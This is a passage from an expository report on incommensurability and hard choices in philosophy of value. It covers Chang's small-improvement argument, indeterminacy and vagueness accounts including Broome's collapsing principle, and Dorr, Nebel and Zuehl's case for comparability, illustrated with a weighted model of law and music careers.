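The sorbet example is better evidence against ignorance than the hiring committee example, since there are no hidden facts about the pie to discover. It isn't conclusive, because a person with both tastes fresh in their mouth could still be wrong about which of two very different pleasures is greater. Forrester considers a class of supposed counterexamples to his view and argues that they fail.

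For choices in which we lack this authority, Chang appeals to practical certainty. On the way to work, you may be confident enough that you turned off the kitchen lights for it to be irrational to go back and check, given what is at stake, even though you don't know that they are off. She says people can be practically certain in the same way that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal. This certainty may be enough for a person to decide, but it does not show that the judgement is true, because someone can be practically certain that the lights are off when they are on.

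Parfit went further and said that the imprecision of such comparisons is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". Those who attribute the apparent imprecision to our ignorance deny this, and his claim, though clear, isn't an argument against them.

### False, or only not true?

Even full information would not establish premise 1. Counting Herbert's hairs does not settle whether he is bald. Similarly, a diner who knows everything about the sorbet and the pie might be unwilling to call either tastier because the question has no definite answer. Chang's example is evidence against ignorance as the explanation for this unwillingness, but it doesn't show whether the comparisons are false or neither true nor false.

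The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ryan Wasserman, Justin Klocksiem and Johan Gustafsson among those who object to the small-improvement argument on these grounds. Call a sentence determinately true if it is true and not a borderline case. What people find in hard cases may support only these weaker premises:

- It is not determinately true that A is better than B, or that B is better than A.
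- It is not determinately true that A+ is better than B.

We can add that A+ is determinately better than A. Then A and B are not determinately equally good, since otherwise A+ would be determinately better than B. So none of the three standard comparisons is determinately true, but it does not follow that they are all false.

The table of weights shows how the two conclusions differ. Suppose now that no single weight is correct, because "better career" is vague and each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is an acceptable way of making it precise. No ranking of law and music holds at every weight, so none is determinately true, and both weaker premises are satisfied. Yet at every weight one of the three standard comparisons does hold, and the original premises 1 and 3 are not both true at any weight.

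Gustafsson (2013), in *Indeterminacy and the Small-Improvement Argument*, argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of the comparisons in it might be indeterminate. He defends this against two objections from Chang, one based on what hard cases are like to the person judging them and the other on the perplexity they cause. Chang's later work puts the worry in terms of choice. If it were merely indeterminate what to do, she says, it would always be rational to settle the question arbitrarily, and the choice would not be hard in the way that choosing a career is. This is a reason to doubt that indeterminacy explains hard choices, but it is an addition to the three premises of the small-improvement argument.

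Definitions can hide the difference between a comparison that is false and one that is merely not determinately true. Elson, who argues that incommensurability is a kind of vagueness, calls two options incommensurate when none of the three standard comparisons is determinately true of them. By that definition, the small-improvement argument succeeds easily, because the weaker premises are enough. But the difference matters for the three friends who disagreed about law and music. On the weaker conclusion, none of them has said anything determinately true, but it doesn't follow that any of them has said anything false.

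### Running the argument backwards

The logic of the small-improvement argument shows only that five claims can't all be true: the three premises, the Substitutability of Equality, and the claim that one of the standard comparisons holds between A and B. Believers in incommensurability give up the last claim, while Regan and Forrester keep it and reject one of the premises.

One could also keep the three premises and the claim that every pair has a ranking, and reject substitution. By premise 1, A and B would then have to be equally good, yet A+ would be better than A without being better than B. This reverses the small-improvement argument and is just as valid. Most people would find its conclusion hard to believe because they already trust substitution more than they trust the claim about rankings, but the small-improvement argument gives them no reason to do so.

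Two papers show how much the preference version of the small-improvement argument depends on its assumptions. Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza argued that its two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) answers that changing one premise removes the conflict. *Small amendment arguments* treats the small improvement as one of three possible small changes that would yield the same conclusion, and works out exactly which conditions of rationality these arguments need to reveal incompleteness. It also suggests that the arguments threaten the possibility of rational choice only if the underlying ranking is complete. The usual worry is the opposite, that a person with no complete ranking has no rational way to choose.

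## Are hard comparisons neither true nor false?

"Better career" may be a vague expression, like "bald". If so, someone could know everything about law and music and still be unable to say which is better, because "Law is better than music" would be neither true nor false. The philosopher John Broome, the best-known defender of this view, argued in 1997 that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and much of the later debate has been about one premise of his argument.

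### Borderline cases

*How It All Relates* (Andersson 2017) describes three features of vague words. Suppose we line people up from the hairiest to the baldest. Some people in the middle are borderline cases, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are bald. No sharp boundary separates the bald from the rest. "Bald" also gives rise to the sorites paradox. Adding one hair surely can't stop a bald man from being bald, but if that held at every step, a man with a full head of hair would be bald.

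Comparatives such as "better" may be less vague than the adjectives they come from. Andersson reads Parfit as suggesting that "good" is vague but "better than" is not, just as "tall" is vague but "taller than" is not. Andersson offers "balder than" as a counterexample. Baldwin has more hair than Harry, but Harry's is better distributed. Baldness depends on both the amount of hair and its distribution, and the meaning of "bald" doesn't fix exactly how much each counts. So it may be neither true nor false that Harry is balder than Baldwin.

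If we pull out fifty of a man's hairs, it is vague how much thicker the others would have to be for him to be exactly as bald as before. Elson calls this a vague exchange rate. He also describes vague comparisons that involve no exchange rate. Suppose that a country's military strength depends only on how many men of military age it has, and that men of 57 are borderline cases. Country A has 20,000 more men of 57 than country B, and B has 10,000 more men of 50 than A. It is then vague which country is stronger, even though strength depends on only one factor.

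In the model of the two careers, the weight on security serves as the exchange rate. On the vagueness view, it is vague which weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is correct.

### Truth at every weight

We need a theory of vagueness to get from vague weights to truth values. Andersson prefers supervaluationism, which the philosopher Kit Fine set out in 1975. It uses admissible sharpenings, which are acceptable ways of making a vague expression precise. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and neither true nor false if it is true on some and false on others.

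Here is the result for the careers, with each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 as a sharpening.

| Sentence | Weights at which it is true | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law is better than music | above 0.5 | neither true nor false |
| Music is better than law | below 0.5 | neither true nor false |
| Law and music are equally good | 0.5 only | neither true nor false |
| Improved law is better than music | above 0.45 | neither true nor false |
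| Improved law is better than law | all | true |
| Law is better, or music is better, or they are equally good | all | true |
| Law and music are incommensurable | none | false |

So the three friends who disagreed about law and music have each said something neither true nor false. But it is false that the careers are incommensurable, because at every weight one of the three standard comparisons holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that, for this reason, philosophers often find indeterminacy less worrying than incommensurability.

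Sharpenings must preserve what Fine called penumbral connections. No admissible sharpening of "tall" counts one man as tall and a taller man as not tall, even if both are borderline cases. Similarly, we must use the same weight for both careers in a comparison. If we could score law using a weight of 0.6 and improved law using a weight of 0.4, law would rank above its improved version.

One drawback of supervaluationism is that it gives up the principle that every statement is either true or false, though it keeps the law that "p or not p" is always true. Andersson also reports an objection from Bertil Rolf, which concerns the claim that for some exact number of hairs, Tom was bald with that many and not bald with one more. The claim is true because every sharpening puts the line somewhere, yet no particular number makes it true. Andersson admits to having no answer, and accepts the theory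 because its rivals seem to have worse drawbacks.

One rival view replaces truth and falsehood with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose "Ann is tall" is true to degree 0.5 and "Ben is tall" to degree 0.4. "Ann is not tall" is then also true to degree 0.5. If the degree of a compound sentence depends only on the degrees of its parts, "Ann is not tall and Ben is tall" is exactly as true as "Ann is tall and Ben is tall", even though Ben, who is shorter, can hardly be tall if Ann isn't.

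According to the epistemic theory, whose leading defender is Timothy Williamson, there are no truth-value gaps. An exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, and vagueness is our ignorance of where that boundary lies. For the careers, this again implies a single correct weight that nobody knows, so "Law is better than music" is either true or false. Andersson concedes that the vagueness view, combined with this theory, seems to reduce to the appeal to ignorance. The epistemic theory preserves classical logic, but many people find it incredible that a single hair could determine whether someone is bald.

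### Broome's argument

Broome's argument assumes that borderline sentences lack a truth value, but it doesn't depend on supervaluationism. In it, we compare a series of options of one kind with a single option of another kind. In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson uses a range of banking jobs that pay from $10,000 to $1m a year and one philosophy job. We can use a series of law careers, each slightly better than the last, and one music career.

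The premise that people dispute is the *collapsing principle*, which Broome took to hold for every comparative:

If it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then it is true that x is more F than y.

The argument then runs:

1. Music is better than the law careers at the bottom of the series, and worse than those at the top.
2. Suppose that somewhere in the middle there is a stretch of law careers that are incommensurable with music. For each of them, all three standard comparisons with music are false.
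3. The stretch has no sharp upper end. So just above it there is a law career, L, for which it is neither true nor false that L is better than music.
4. It is false that music is better than L, because L is better than the careers in the stretch and music is not better than any of those.
5. By the collapsing principle, L is better than music, which contradicts step 3.

Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore deny either that there is a range of incommensurable options or that the range has a vague boundary. Broome thought a perfectly sharp boundary implausible, so he denied that there is such a range.

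The career model can supply a concrete L. Suppose that all the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are correct, so that one career is better than another only if it scores higher at every one of them, and that 0.39 is a borderline case of a correct weight. Let L be the law career with both its scores raised by 0.85. L beats music by 6.85 to 6.80 at a weight of 0.4, but loses by 6.80 to 6.83 at 0.39. Because 0.39 is a borderline case, it is neither true nor false that L is better than music. Music is certainly not better than L, since L leads by 7.35 to 6.50 at a weight of 0.5. The collapsing principle therefore implies that L is better, but that would require 0.39 to be definitely incorrect rather than borderline.

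On the vagueness view, the principle does not apply to the original law career. Neither "law is better than music" nor "music is better than law" is false, so the principle's first condition fails. The principle excludes one-sided indeterminacy, where one option is definitely not better and the other might or might not be.

Broome supports the principle by comparing the case to a pair of scales, where the slightest tilt makes one object heavier. Andersson gives a version of another of Broome's arguments, about a prize for the best philosopher. Suppose that Cleo is not better than David, but we can't say that David is not better than Cleo. Tossing a coin would be wrong, because Cleo clearly isn't the best. So David should get the prize, and since it goes to the best philosopher, he must be better than Cleo. An opponent can reply that perhaps nobody should get the prize. The asymmetry may show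 only that David is *not worse* than Cleo, which is weaker than what the principle requires.

Andersson notes Rabinowicz's point that, even if the principle is true, the argument excludes only options that are definitely incommensurable. If it is indeterminate whether a law career is incommensurable with a music career, "music is better" is not false, so the principle does not apply. Rabinowicz also doubts that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, and has shown how to add vagueness to a formal model that allows different types of incommensurability.

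The principle may also be a problem for Broome's own view. Borderline cases seem to have vague boundaries too. It should be unclear, for example, whether some law careers are definitely better than music or only borderline better. But Andersson reports an objection that anyone who finds the principle appealing should accept a similar one for these second-order cases, and that it would rule them out. The vagueness view would then imply a sharp boundary between definite and borderline cases, the kind of boundary Broome found implausible in incommensurability.

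### Rhetoric, narrow minds and large countries

Erik Carlson proposed an early counterexample to the collapsing principle in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly counts, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. Rhetorical skill certainly doesn't make anyone a worse philosopher, so Beth is definitely not better than Alf. But it may be indeterminate whether it makes someone a better one. If so, it is neither true nor false that Alf is better than Beth, which is impossible under the collapsing principle.

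Broome replied that the example assumes the kind of indeterminacy that the principle rules out, and so cannot show that such indeterminacy exists. Cristian Constantinescu instead proposed restricting the principle to comparisons that involve no indeterminately relevant properties. Carlson objected that the restricted principle needs a separate argument, and that it couldn't exclude incommensurability in the cases it no longer covers. Careers might well be among those cases, since it isn't obvious that prestige, for example, either definitely makes a career better or definitely doesn't.

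Johan Gustafsson found a counterexample that avoids this dispute. In Andersson's retelling, being narrow-minded definitely makes someone a worse philosopher. Alf is definitely not narrow-minded, Beth is a borderline case, and they are otherwise alike. So Beth is not better than Alf, and it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. Andersson replies by applying a version of the principle to "narrow-minded". Beth is then definitely more narrow-minded than Alf, which makes Alf definitely better. But this reply works only if more of a bad quality always makes a person worse. Carlson's counterexample is that it may be bad for a cavalier to be short without a taller cavalier always being better than a shorter one.

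Elson removes the differences of degree. He is a "country size snob" who prefers to holiday in large countries, but he cares only whether a country is large, not about its exact size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Suppose the three are equally good destinations in every other way.

- Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is not false that France is better than Ireland. By the collapsing principle France is better, so France must be large.
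- France is definitely not better than China, but it is not false that China is better than France. By the principle China is better, so France must not be large.

Elson concludes that the principle is false if borderline cases are possible, because it then leads to a contradiction, and empty if they are not, because it then has nothing to apply to. Without borderline cases, nobody could explain incommensurability as vagueness anyway. His inference from "France is better than Ireland" to "France is large" relies on his odd preferences, since he cares about a country's size only insofar as it makes the country large.

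Andersson answers that France is better than Ireland because it is bigger, and that China is better than France for the same reason. This reply drops the condition that size within a category makes no difference, and Andersson admits that it might not be too convincing. In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) argues against Elson that the collapsing principle is compatible with borderline cases, but still thinks the principle is implausible.

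### A weaker principle

Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose to save Broome's argument by weakening its premise. Where the original principle implies that x is better than y, theirs implies only that x is better *or equally good*. France is then at least as good as Ireland, and China at least as good as France. This doesn't imply that France is large or that it isn't, so the contradiction disappears. Carlson had already pointed out, in *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (2013), that Elson's example doesn't refute the weaker principle.

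It is still strong enough to rule out a range of incommensurable options with vague boundaries. The law career L was supposed to be on the border between being better than music and being incommensurable with it. If L is definitely at least as good as music, it is definitely not incommensurable with music, so it isn't on that border.

The career model gives some support to the weaker principle. If both of law's scores rise by exactly 0.8, and the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are again treated as sharpenings, law ties with music at 0.4 and beats it at every higher weight. "Music is better" is then false at every weight, while "law is better" is true at all of them but one. The original principle therefore implies that law is better than music, but under supervaluationism that sentence has no truth value. However, "law is at least as good as music" is true at every weight. A defender of the vagueness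 view who uses this model therefore has a reason to prefer the weaker principle.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome doesn't adopt the weaker principle. He accepts that Elson's counterexample is sound and that the original principle is not true in every case. But he sees no independent attraction in the weaker one, and thinks there are no grounds for keeping it once the original is refuted. He adds that Elson's example relies on a highly contrived property, and that the original principle may well be true in common cases. He therefore still counts the original principle as some evidence against incommensurability, though no longer as proof.

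His new argument is about gradation. As the law careers in the series improve, they seem to compare more and more favourably with music, even where neither is definitely better. Vagueness can explain this. Improved law beats music at every weight at which the original does, and also at weights between 0.45 and 0.5. So improved law has a stronger claim than the original to be better than music, although neither claim is true. In an incommensurable stretch, by contrast, each law career is definitely neither better nor worse than music, and this is equally true of all of them.

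Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, because something other than vagueness could produce the gradation. For example, someone who thinks that every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is correct can say that improved law outscores music at more of the correct weights. This requires the extra assumption that the number of weights favouring a career affects how well it compares. Broome relies more heavily on a puzzle about people who make several hard choices in a row, which he thinks vagueness solves better.

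### The argument from parsimony

The vagueness view does not need the collapsing principle. Andersson and Elson both argue that everyone already accepts vagueness and that it is enough to explain hard comparisons, so we need not add incommensurability. Andersson allows that ignorance explains some hard cases, and uses vagueness to explain the others.

Elson argues that if ordinary language is vague, evaluative language must be too. In his example, three people each give £5 a month to charity. King is rich and therefore stingy, Pauper is not rich and therefore not stingy, and Merchant is borderline rich. The three are otherwise the same, so whether each is stingy depends on whether they are rich. Calling Merchant definitely stingy, or definitely not stingy, would contradict this, so she must be a borderline case of stinginess too.

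Elson also thinks that vague exchange rates explain why hard comparisons occur where they do. Hard comparisons are common when each option is better in some respect, because the exchange rate affects the ranking only in those cases. Some comparisons of this kind are still easy, because one option is better at every acceptable rate. A polar bear trip that costs 5 kronor more than a beach holiday but is far better in every other way is the better holiday. Exact ties are rare, because a tie would have to hold at every acceptable rate. In the career model, law and music tie at only one weight in the whole range.

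A believer in incommensurability can give the same explanation by treating all the weights as correct, and Elson doesn't deny that rival accounts can explain these cases. He argues that his account has the advantage of relying on vagueness, which we need anyway, whereas as far as he knows nobody posits the failure of all three standard comparisons outside the evaluative domain. Handfield's invented comparative "more fleepish", which requires a difference of two inches in height, at least shows that such failures are possible there. Elson accepts that this kind of structure is coherent but doubts that our actual evaluations have it. He considers sports in which athletes compete in several events and we know only their position in each. If positions could not be traded off, any two athletes who each beat the other in some event would be unranked. In practice, organisers rank athletes by awarding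 points for each position and adding them up.

Giving up the collapsing principle leaves Elson with an awkward result. No standard comparison is determinately true of Alf and Beth, so by his definition they are incommensurate, even though Alf is definitely no worse than Beth. Elson accepts this and says it isn't clear whether a department may hire Beth. But the department could avoid the problem by hiring Alf, while the choice between law and music has no such safe option.

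Parsimony gives a presumption in favour of vagueness, and Elson claims no more than that. He allows that both phenomena might exist. The argument puts the burden on his opponents to find a feature of hard comparisons that vagueness can't explain.

### Can a coin settle it?

Chang argues that hard comparisons are not borderline cases. In her example, Jack has to sort people into a "bald" pile and a "not bald" pile. He knows all the facts, and Herbert is a borderline case, so Jack may as well flip a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they don't really disagree, because each has made an arbitrary stipulation. Now suppose that Jack and Jill must sort Mozart and Michelangelo by which of them is more creative. Chang says that a coin flip would not settle this question, and that if they choose different piles, they disagree substantively and can offer arguments on both sides. In *Hard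 Choices* she adds that hard choices are not plausibly a matter of language.

The career model helps to show the appeal of this. A person who stipulates a weight of 0.6 gets the answer that law is better, but she has hardly found out which career is better. But the same is true of a man who stipulates that baldness begins at 10,000 hairs: he has hardly found out whether Herbert is bald. Chang agrees that the coin doesn't make Herbert bald. Chang needs a reason to think that a question about the careers remains open after the stipulation, when none remains about Herbert.

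Andersson suggests that we hesitate to settle hard comparisons by flipping a coin because we usually don't know whether the case is vague or has a hidden answer. This explains much ordinary hesitation, but not Chang's example, in which the players have full information.

Elson's reply addresses the fully informed case. He asks what Jack and Jill could still be arguing about if they know everything and agree that neither artist is more creative. An argument that creativity favours Mozart would be an argument that Mozart is more creative, which both have already rejected. Elson thinks the contrast with baldness comes from other differences between the examples, such as the far larger number of things that bear on creativity.

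To test this, Elson imagines two versions of a case in which selectors must fill the last place at a university. One applicant has test scores about 5% higher, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. In the first version, the selectors must admit the better candidate. In the second, they must admit whoever has higher scores, unless that person has done "substantially" fewer hours of volunteering, and the difference in hours is a borderline case of "substantial". He thinks the selectors are permitted, and perhaps even required, to choose arbitrarily in both versions, because the rules don't determine whom to admit in either.

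The two versions seem alike in filling the place, but it is less clear that they match on Chang's claim, which was about whether a question remains afterwards. A selector who had to find the better candidate might still wonder whether she had chosen correctly. One who applied the rule about volunteering hours would probably think the rule was badly written.

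## Does the meaning of "better" rule incomparability out?

Even if vagueness explains most hard comparisons, a few careers might still be incommensurable. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that the logic of words like "better" leaves no room for such cases. They think that every comparative expression in a natural language obeys a principle they call Comparability:

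If x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then at least one of the two is at least as F as the other.

F can be any word that comes in degrees, such as "good", "tall" or "funny". The opening condition excludes roughly the pairs that Chang calls noncomparable, even though everything may seem to be at least as tall as itself. It is doubtful, for example, that the square root of two is at least as tall as itself, so Dorr and colleagues don't have to rank it against the Eiffel Tower. Law and music both satisfy the condition, because each is surely at least as good a career as itself.

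Dorr and colleagues call two things incomparable if both satisfy the condition and neither is at least as F as the other. This definition covers everything this report calls incommensurable, including pairs that Chang would call comparable because they are on a par. So if Comparability is true, no two things are on a par either.

F must have the same meaning throughout. Neither a seminar nor Fifth Avenue is as long as the other, but "long" refers to time for the seminar and distance for the avenue.

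To argue that a principle like this belongs to logic, Dorr and colleagues borrow an example from Wheeler. If someone invents the word "glof" and truly says that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. So transitivity seems to come with the comparative form, whatever the adjective. They claim the same for Comparability, though they don't claim that everyone who denies it misunderstands English.

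Some phrases joined by "and" look like exceptions. *Reasons and Persons* is more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Perhaps "a good career" works like "a secure and fulfilling career", but phrases like this also break a rule that "better" follows. If two books are equally edifying and one is more entertaining, that one is still not "more edifying and entertaining", because it is not more edifying. But if two careers are equally secure and one is more fulfilling, that one is better.

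### Good careers and careers that are not good

Comparability has a surprising amount of support from a sentence that hardly anyone would dispute, that a good career is better than one that isn't good. The derivation needs two more principles:

- *Strict Comparison*: x is more F than y if and only if x is at least as F as y and y is not at least as F as x.
- *Monotonicity*: if x is F, and y is at least as F as x, then y is F.

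Suppose that music is a good career and law is not.

1. If law were at least as good as music, law would be a good career too, by Monotonicity. So law is not at least as good as music.
2. By Comparability, music is at least as good as law.
3. By Strict Comparison, music is better than law.

The same steps take us from "Kara is healthy and Sam is not" to "Kara is healthier than Sam". Dorr and colleagues call this pattern Strong Monotonicity.

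If anything good is better than anything that isn't, the small-improvement argument is in trouble. Suppose the improved legal career is good and the original is not. If music is a good career, it is better than the original legal career. If music is not a good career, the improved legal career is better than music. So music can't be incommensurable with both legal careers.

But believers in incommensurability should expect such cases everywhere. For any two clarinet careers that differ by $10 a year, there seems to be some law career that is neither better nor worse than either. These cases link all possible careers in a chain. If one of two linked careers can't be good unless the other is too, then either every career is good or none is, which is absurd.

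One reply is that the chain breaks at the boundary. Suppose clarinet careers become good at $60,000 a year. No career in any field could then be incommensurable both with a clarinet career that pays slightly less and with one that pays slightly more, although such cases would be common at $50,000 and at $70,000. That is hard to believe, and the chain would also need a separate break for every other expression that follows the same pattern as "good", including "very good", "extremely good" and superlatives. For example, if Parmesan is one of the best cheeses and Grana Padano isn't, Parmesan is better.

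The other response is to reject Strong Monotonicity, as Gustafsson has done for "good". In the career model, suppose that every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is correct, and that a career is good if it totals at least 6.1 at all of them. Music is then good, because its totals range from 6.2 to 6.8, but law is not, because it scores only 6.0 at a weight of 0.4. Yet music is not better than law, because at a weight of 0.6 law scores 7.0 and music only 6.2.

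A believer in incommensurability could soften this result by saying that a career is *not* good only if it falls short at every correct weight. Any good career would then outscore any career that is not good, whatever the weight. But law falls short at only some weights, so it would be neither good nor not good. This means rejecting the law of excluded middle, "p or not p", which Dorr and colleagues assume without defending. If we treated "better" in the same way, "law is better than music" would be neither true nor false, as on the vagueness view.

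### "Not as good" and "no better"

Dorr and colleagues find further support in three everyday inferences:

- Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better.
- Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's, so Kyle's is at least as good.
- Taylor's paper is no less interesting than Kyle's, so it is at least as interesting.

If the papers were incommensurable in the relevant respect, each inference would have a true premise and a false conclusion. Dorr and colleagues think the inferences seem valid because Comparability is true and speakers take for granted that both papers can be rated.

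An opponent needs another explanation of why the three inferences seem to work. Perhaps people hear "not as good" as "worse", just as they often hear "not happy" as "rather unhappy". But "not sad" does not suggest "rather happy", whereas the inferences seem to work for any adjective. It is also fine to say "I'm not happy, but I'm not unhappy either", but much less so to say that Cassidy is no less happy than Riley but not at least as happy.

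Perhaps, instead, anyone who compares two papers presupposes that they can be ranked. Presuppositions usually remain when a sentence is put inside an "if" clause. Someone who says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he would take it to a special garage" takes for granted that Ryan has a Ferrari. But someone who says "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−" does not seem to take for granted that the papers can be ranked. The proposal would also be a problem for defenders of the small-improvement argument, since the argument's premises would presuppose that its conclusion is false.

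These inferences are weaker evidence than the one about Kara and Sam. Dorr and colleagues report a referee's observation that the first inference looks less compelling if its premise begins with "it is not the case that" instead of using "isn't". They reply that speakers may use the longer phrase to object to a remark rather than to call it false. That may be so, but a careful speaker would also use it to deny that any of the three standard comparisons holds. This doubt doesn't affect the claim that a good career is better than one that isn't good.

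### Neither funnier, and not equally funny

People say things that seem to contradict Comparability. For example, someone might say that George Carlin was not funnier than Richard Pryor, Pryor was not funnier than Carlin, and they were not equally funny. Dorr and colleagues compare this to saying that a man with thinning hair is not bald, but he's not *not* bald either. Taken literally, that is a contradiction, but we understand it because we hear "not" as "not definitely". Understood the same way, the remark about the comedians means that neither was definitely funnier and they were not definitely equally funny, which is consistent with Comparability.

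They find some confirmation in how cautiously philosophers describe their examples. Parfit writes that there are "no precise truths" about which of two very different ordeals is worse, and others say that we can't decide or that the answer is unclear. People talk about borderline cases in this way. Those who deny transitivity, by contrast, simply assert that one thing is worse than another.

Dorr and colleagues also reply to what they call the trade-off argument. The linguist Hans Kamp described two men, Smith, who is much better at solving mathematical problems, and Jones, who is more quick-witted. Ranking them in cleverness requires weighing these abilities in a particular way, and nothing seems to favour one weighting over the others, so neither man seems cleverer. Dorr and colleagues answer that a single correct weighting is no harder to believe in than a single cent that separates good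 careers from the rest, and that anyone who keeps excluded middle for vague words already has to accept a cutoff that sharp.

They diagnose the small-improvement argument much as Gustafsson did. They hold that people are entitled to accept only the weaker premises, which have "not definitely" in place of "not".

They add that the argument seems to prove too much. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, so the committee must look at their writing samples. It would be pedantic to object that one more class as a teaching assistant would have made one CV slightly better, and so better than the other. When we compare very different things, we may use "equally good" in a coarse way that ignores small differences. Comparing law with improved law makes us attend to those differences. "Equally good" then requires a closer match, and even a slight advantage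 is enough for "better". Each premise could therefore be true in its own context, though no single context makes them all true.

Chang replied to this kind of diagnosis by arguing that borderline cases feel different from hard comparisons and that a stipulation can settle borderline cases. Dorr and colleagues test this with two series of steadily improving careers, such as law and music. Each law career is neither better nor worse than the music career beside it, and that music career is neither better nor worse than the next law career. At each step, people would deny that one career is good and its neighbour isn't. But if all these denials were true, the last career could not be good unless the first one was. This is the sorites paradox, and the denials don't seem to feel any different from the original comparisons.

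This example is most persuasive to people who accept Strong Monotonicity. Someone who rejects it has less reason to deny that a good career can be incommensurable with one that isn't good. She can agree that "good" is vague and still hold that the comparisons are definitely false.

### A different scale for each comparison

Benbaji (2008) had already developed the idea of a change in context in *Parity, Intransitivity, And A Context-Sensitive Degree Analysis of Gradablity*. The paper discusses Chang's comparison of Mozart, Michelangelo and "Mozart+", an imaginary Mozart who wrote one more piece. Mozart+ seems more creative than Mozart, but not more creative than Michelangelo.

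On Benbaji's account, we measure these differences on two scales. The two Mozarts differ only in productivity, so we can compare them piece by piece. Comparing either with Michelangelo requires an overall scale, which may have only a few broad grades. All three artists are in the top grade, so they are "crudely equal" in creativity. "More creative than" works normally on each scale, and the appearance of incommensurability comes from switching between the two.

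To apply this to careers, suppose that the correct weight is 0.5 and that overall grades run from 6 to 7, 7 to 8 and so on. Law and music score 6.5 and improved law scores 6.9, so all three are in the same grade. But another improvement of 0.4 would raise law to 7.3, putting it in a higher grade than music. Benbaji accepts results like this. A judo student, for example, may need to do only slightly better to earn a black belt, and the threshold may be vague.

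His account seems to imply that Mozart+ is both more creative than Mozart and equally creative. Benbaji replies that only the first claim is true in the contexts where we usually compare the two. A better objection compares two rectangles of equal length. The wider one has the larger area, even though we can tell this from the widths without multiplying anything. Similarly, improved law totals 0.4 more than law at every weight, so it seems to be better overall, though we can know this without weighing security against fulfilment. Benbaji rejects the analogy because he thinks that comparisons between near-identical items don't involve the weights at all. But the small-improvement argument uses overall goodness as the standard in every line, so its defenders can fairly say that they never changed the standard.

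### How much sugar makes a difference

Like Elson, Silk argues in *Comparative Vagueness* that comparatives can be vague even when only one dimension matters. Suppose you like sugar in your coffee but don't care about exact amounts. Adding one microgram never seems to make a cup tastier than your usual one if it wasn't already. Yet some sweeter cups are tastier. The example works even if you could taste every extra microgram.

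Silk explains this by changing the logic of "as tasty as". Let f(x) be the amount of sugar in cup x, and let ε be the smallest difference that matters. Then:

- x is tastier than y if f(x) − f(y) is greater than ε.
- x is as tasty as y if the difference between them, in either direction, is no more than ε.

In Silk's example ε is 0.3 teaspoons, and three of the cups contain 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 teaspoons. The sweetest cup is tastier than the least sweet, but the middle cup is as tasty as both. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, with the middle cup in place of music. Yet every pair has a ranking, because Silk's relation is complete. The small-improvement argument relies on the Substitutability of Equality, which fails here.

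This semantics allows one to keep Comparability and reject the small-improvement argument. But Dorr and colleagues can't use it, because they assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, and under this semantics it isn't.

It also doesn't fit Raz's example very well. Two successive differences that each matter must add up to more than 0.6 teaspoons, so no cup could be as tasty as both the first and the last. But someone could improve the legal career twice and still find it neither better nor worse than music. In the career model, after two improvements of 0.3, law would still score 6.6 to music's 6.8 at a weight of 0.4. When dimensions can't be compared, Silk allows partial versions of the relation, which aren't complete. So a theory of what "-er" means could leave open whether law and music have a ranking.

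### Which friend is right?

If Dorr and colleagues are right, it is true that either law is better than music, music is better than law, or they are equally good. It would then be false that the careers are incommensurable, and the three friends who disagreed about them could not all have said something false.

Comparability doesn't imply that one of the friends spoke truly. It is compatible with supervaluationism, on which each friend's remark may be neither true nor false, and with the epistemic theory of vagueness, on which one friend is right but nobody can know which. Dorr and colleagues don't choose between these theories, but they assume excluded middle. They suggest that anyone who rejects it should consider a conditional version of their principle: if x is not at least as F as y, then y is at least as F as x.

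### Complete preferences and exact degrees of belief

In a companion paper, *Consequences of comparability* (2021), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl apply the principle to people's minds and conclude that everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences. On their view, if you have some preferences about law and some about music, you either prefer one to the other or are indifferent between them.

"Prefer" is not a comparative, so extending the argument to preferences requires a further premise, that you prefer x to y if and only if you like x more than y. This premise is supported by how incoherent it sounds to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it. Irish usually expresses preference with a comparative, and "I prefer tea to coffee" is literally "tea is better with me than coffee". If, for any two options, you must like one more than the other or like them equally,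 then your preferences are complete. Someone who finds no preference between law and music may have one without knowing it.

If the conclusions about preference are false, the link between preferring and liking is more likely to be mistaken than Comparability is, although many will take these conclusions as a reason to reject Comparability. Together with transitivity, that link implies that nobody, however irrational, can prefer x to y and y to z without preferring x to z. Most decision theorists think irrational people can have such preferences.

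The paper also argues that people's degrees of belief, or credences, are exact numbers. Suppose Ann has some confidence that average global temperatures will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Most writers on the subject doubt that any exact number describes her confidence. Dorr and colleagues compare her with someone who is certain that a ball will be drawn at random from an urn in which three of the four balls are red. That person has a credence of 0.75 that the ball will be red, and urns with other mixes of balls give every other fraction from 0 to 1. By Comparability, Ann is more confident, less confident or equally confident about the temperature than the person at each urn is about drawing red. At most one fraction can match her confidence, because people with different credences are not equally confident. So a single number separates the fractions below her confidence from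 those above it, and Dorr and colleagues take that number to be her credence.

Finally, they conclude that there is almost always one thing you ought to do, because you ought to do what is best and exact ties are very rare. But they distinguish "ought" from "must", so you may be permitted to take the second-best option even though you ought to take the best.

### Words and values

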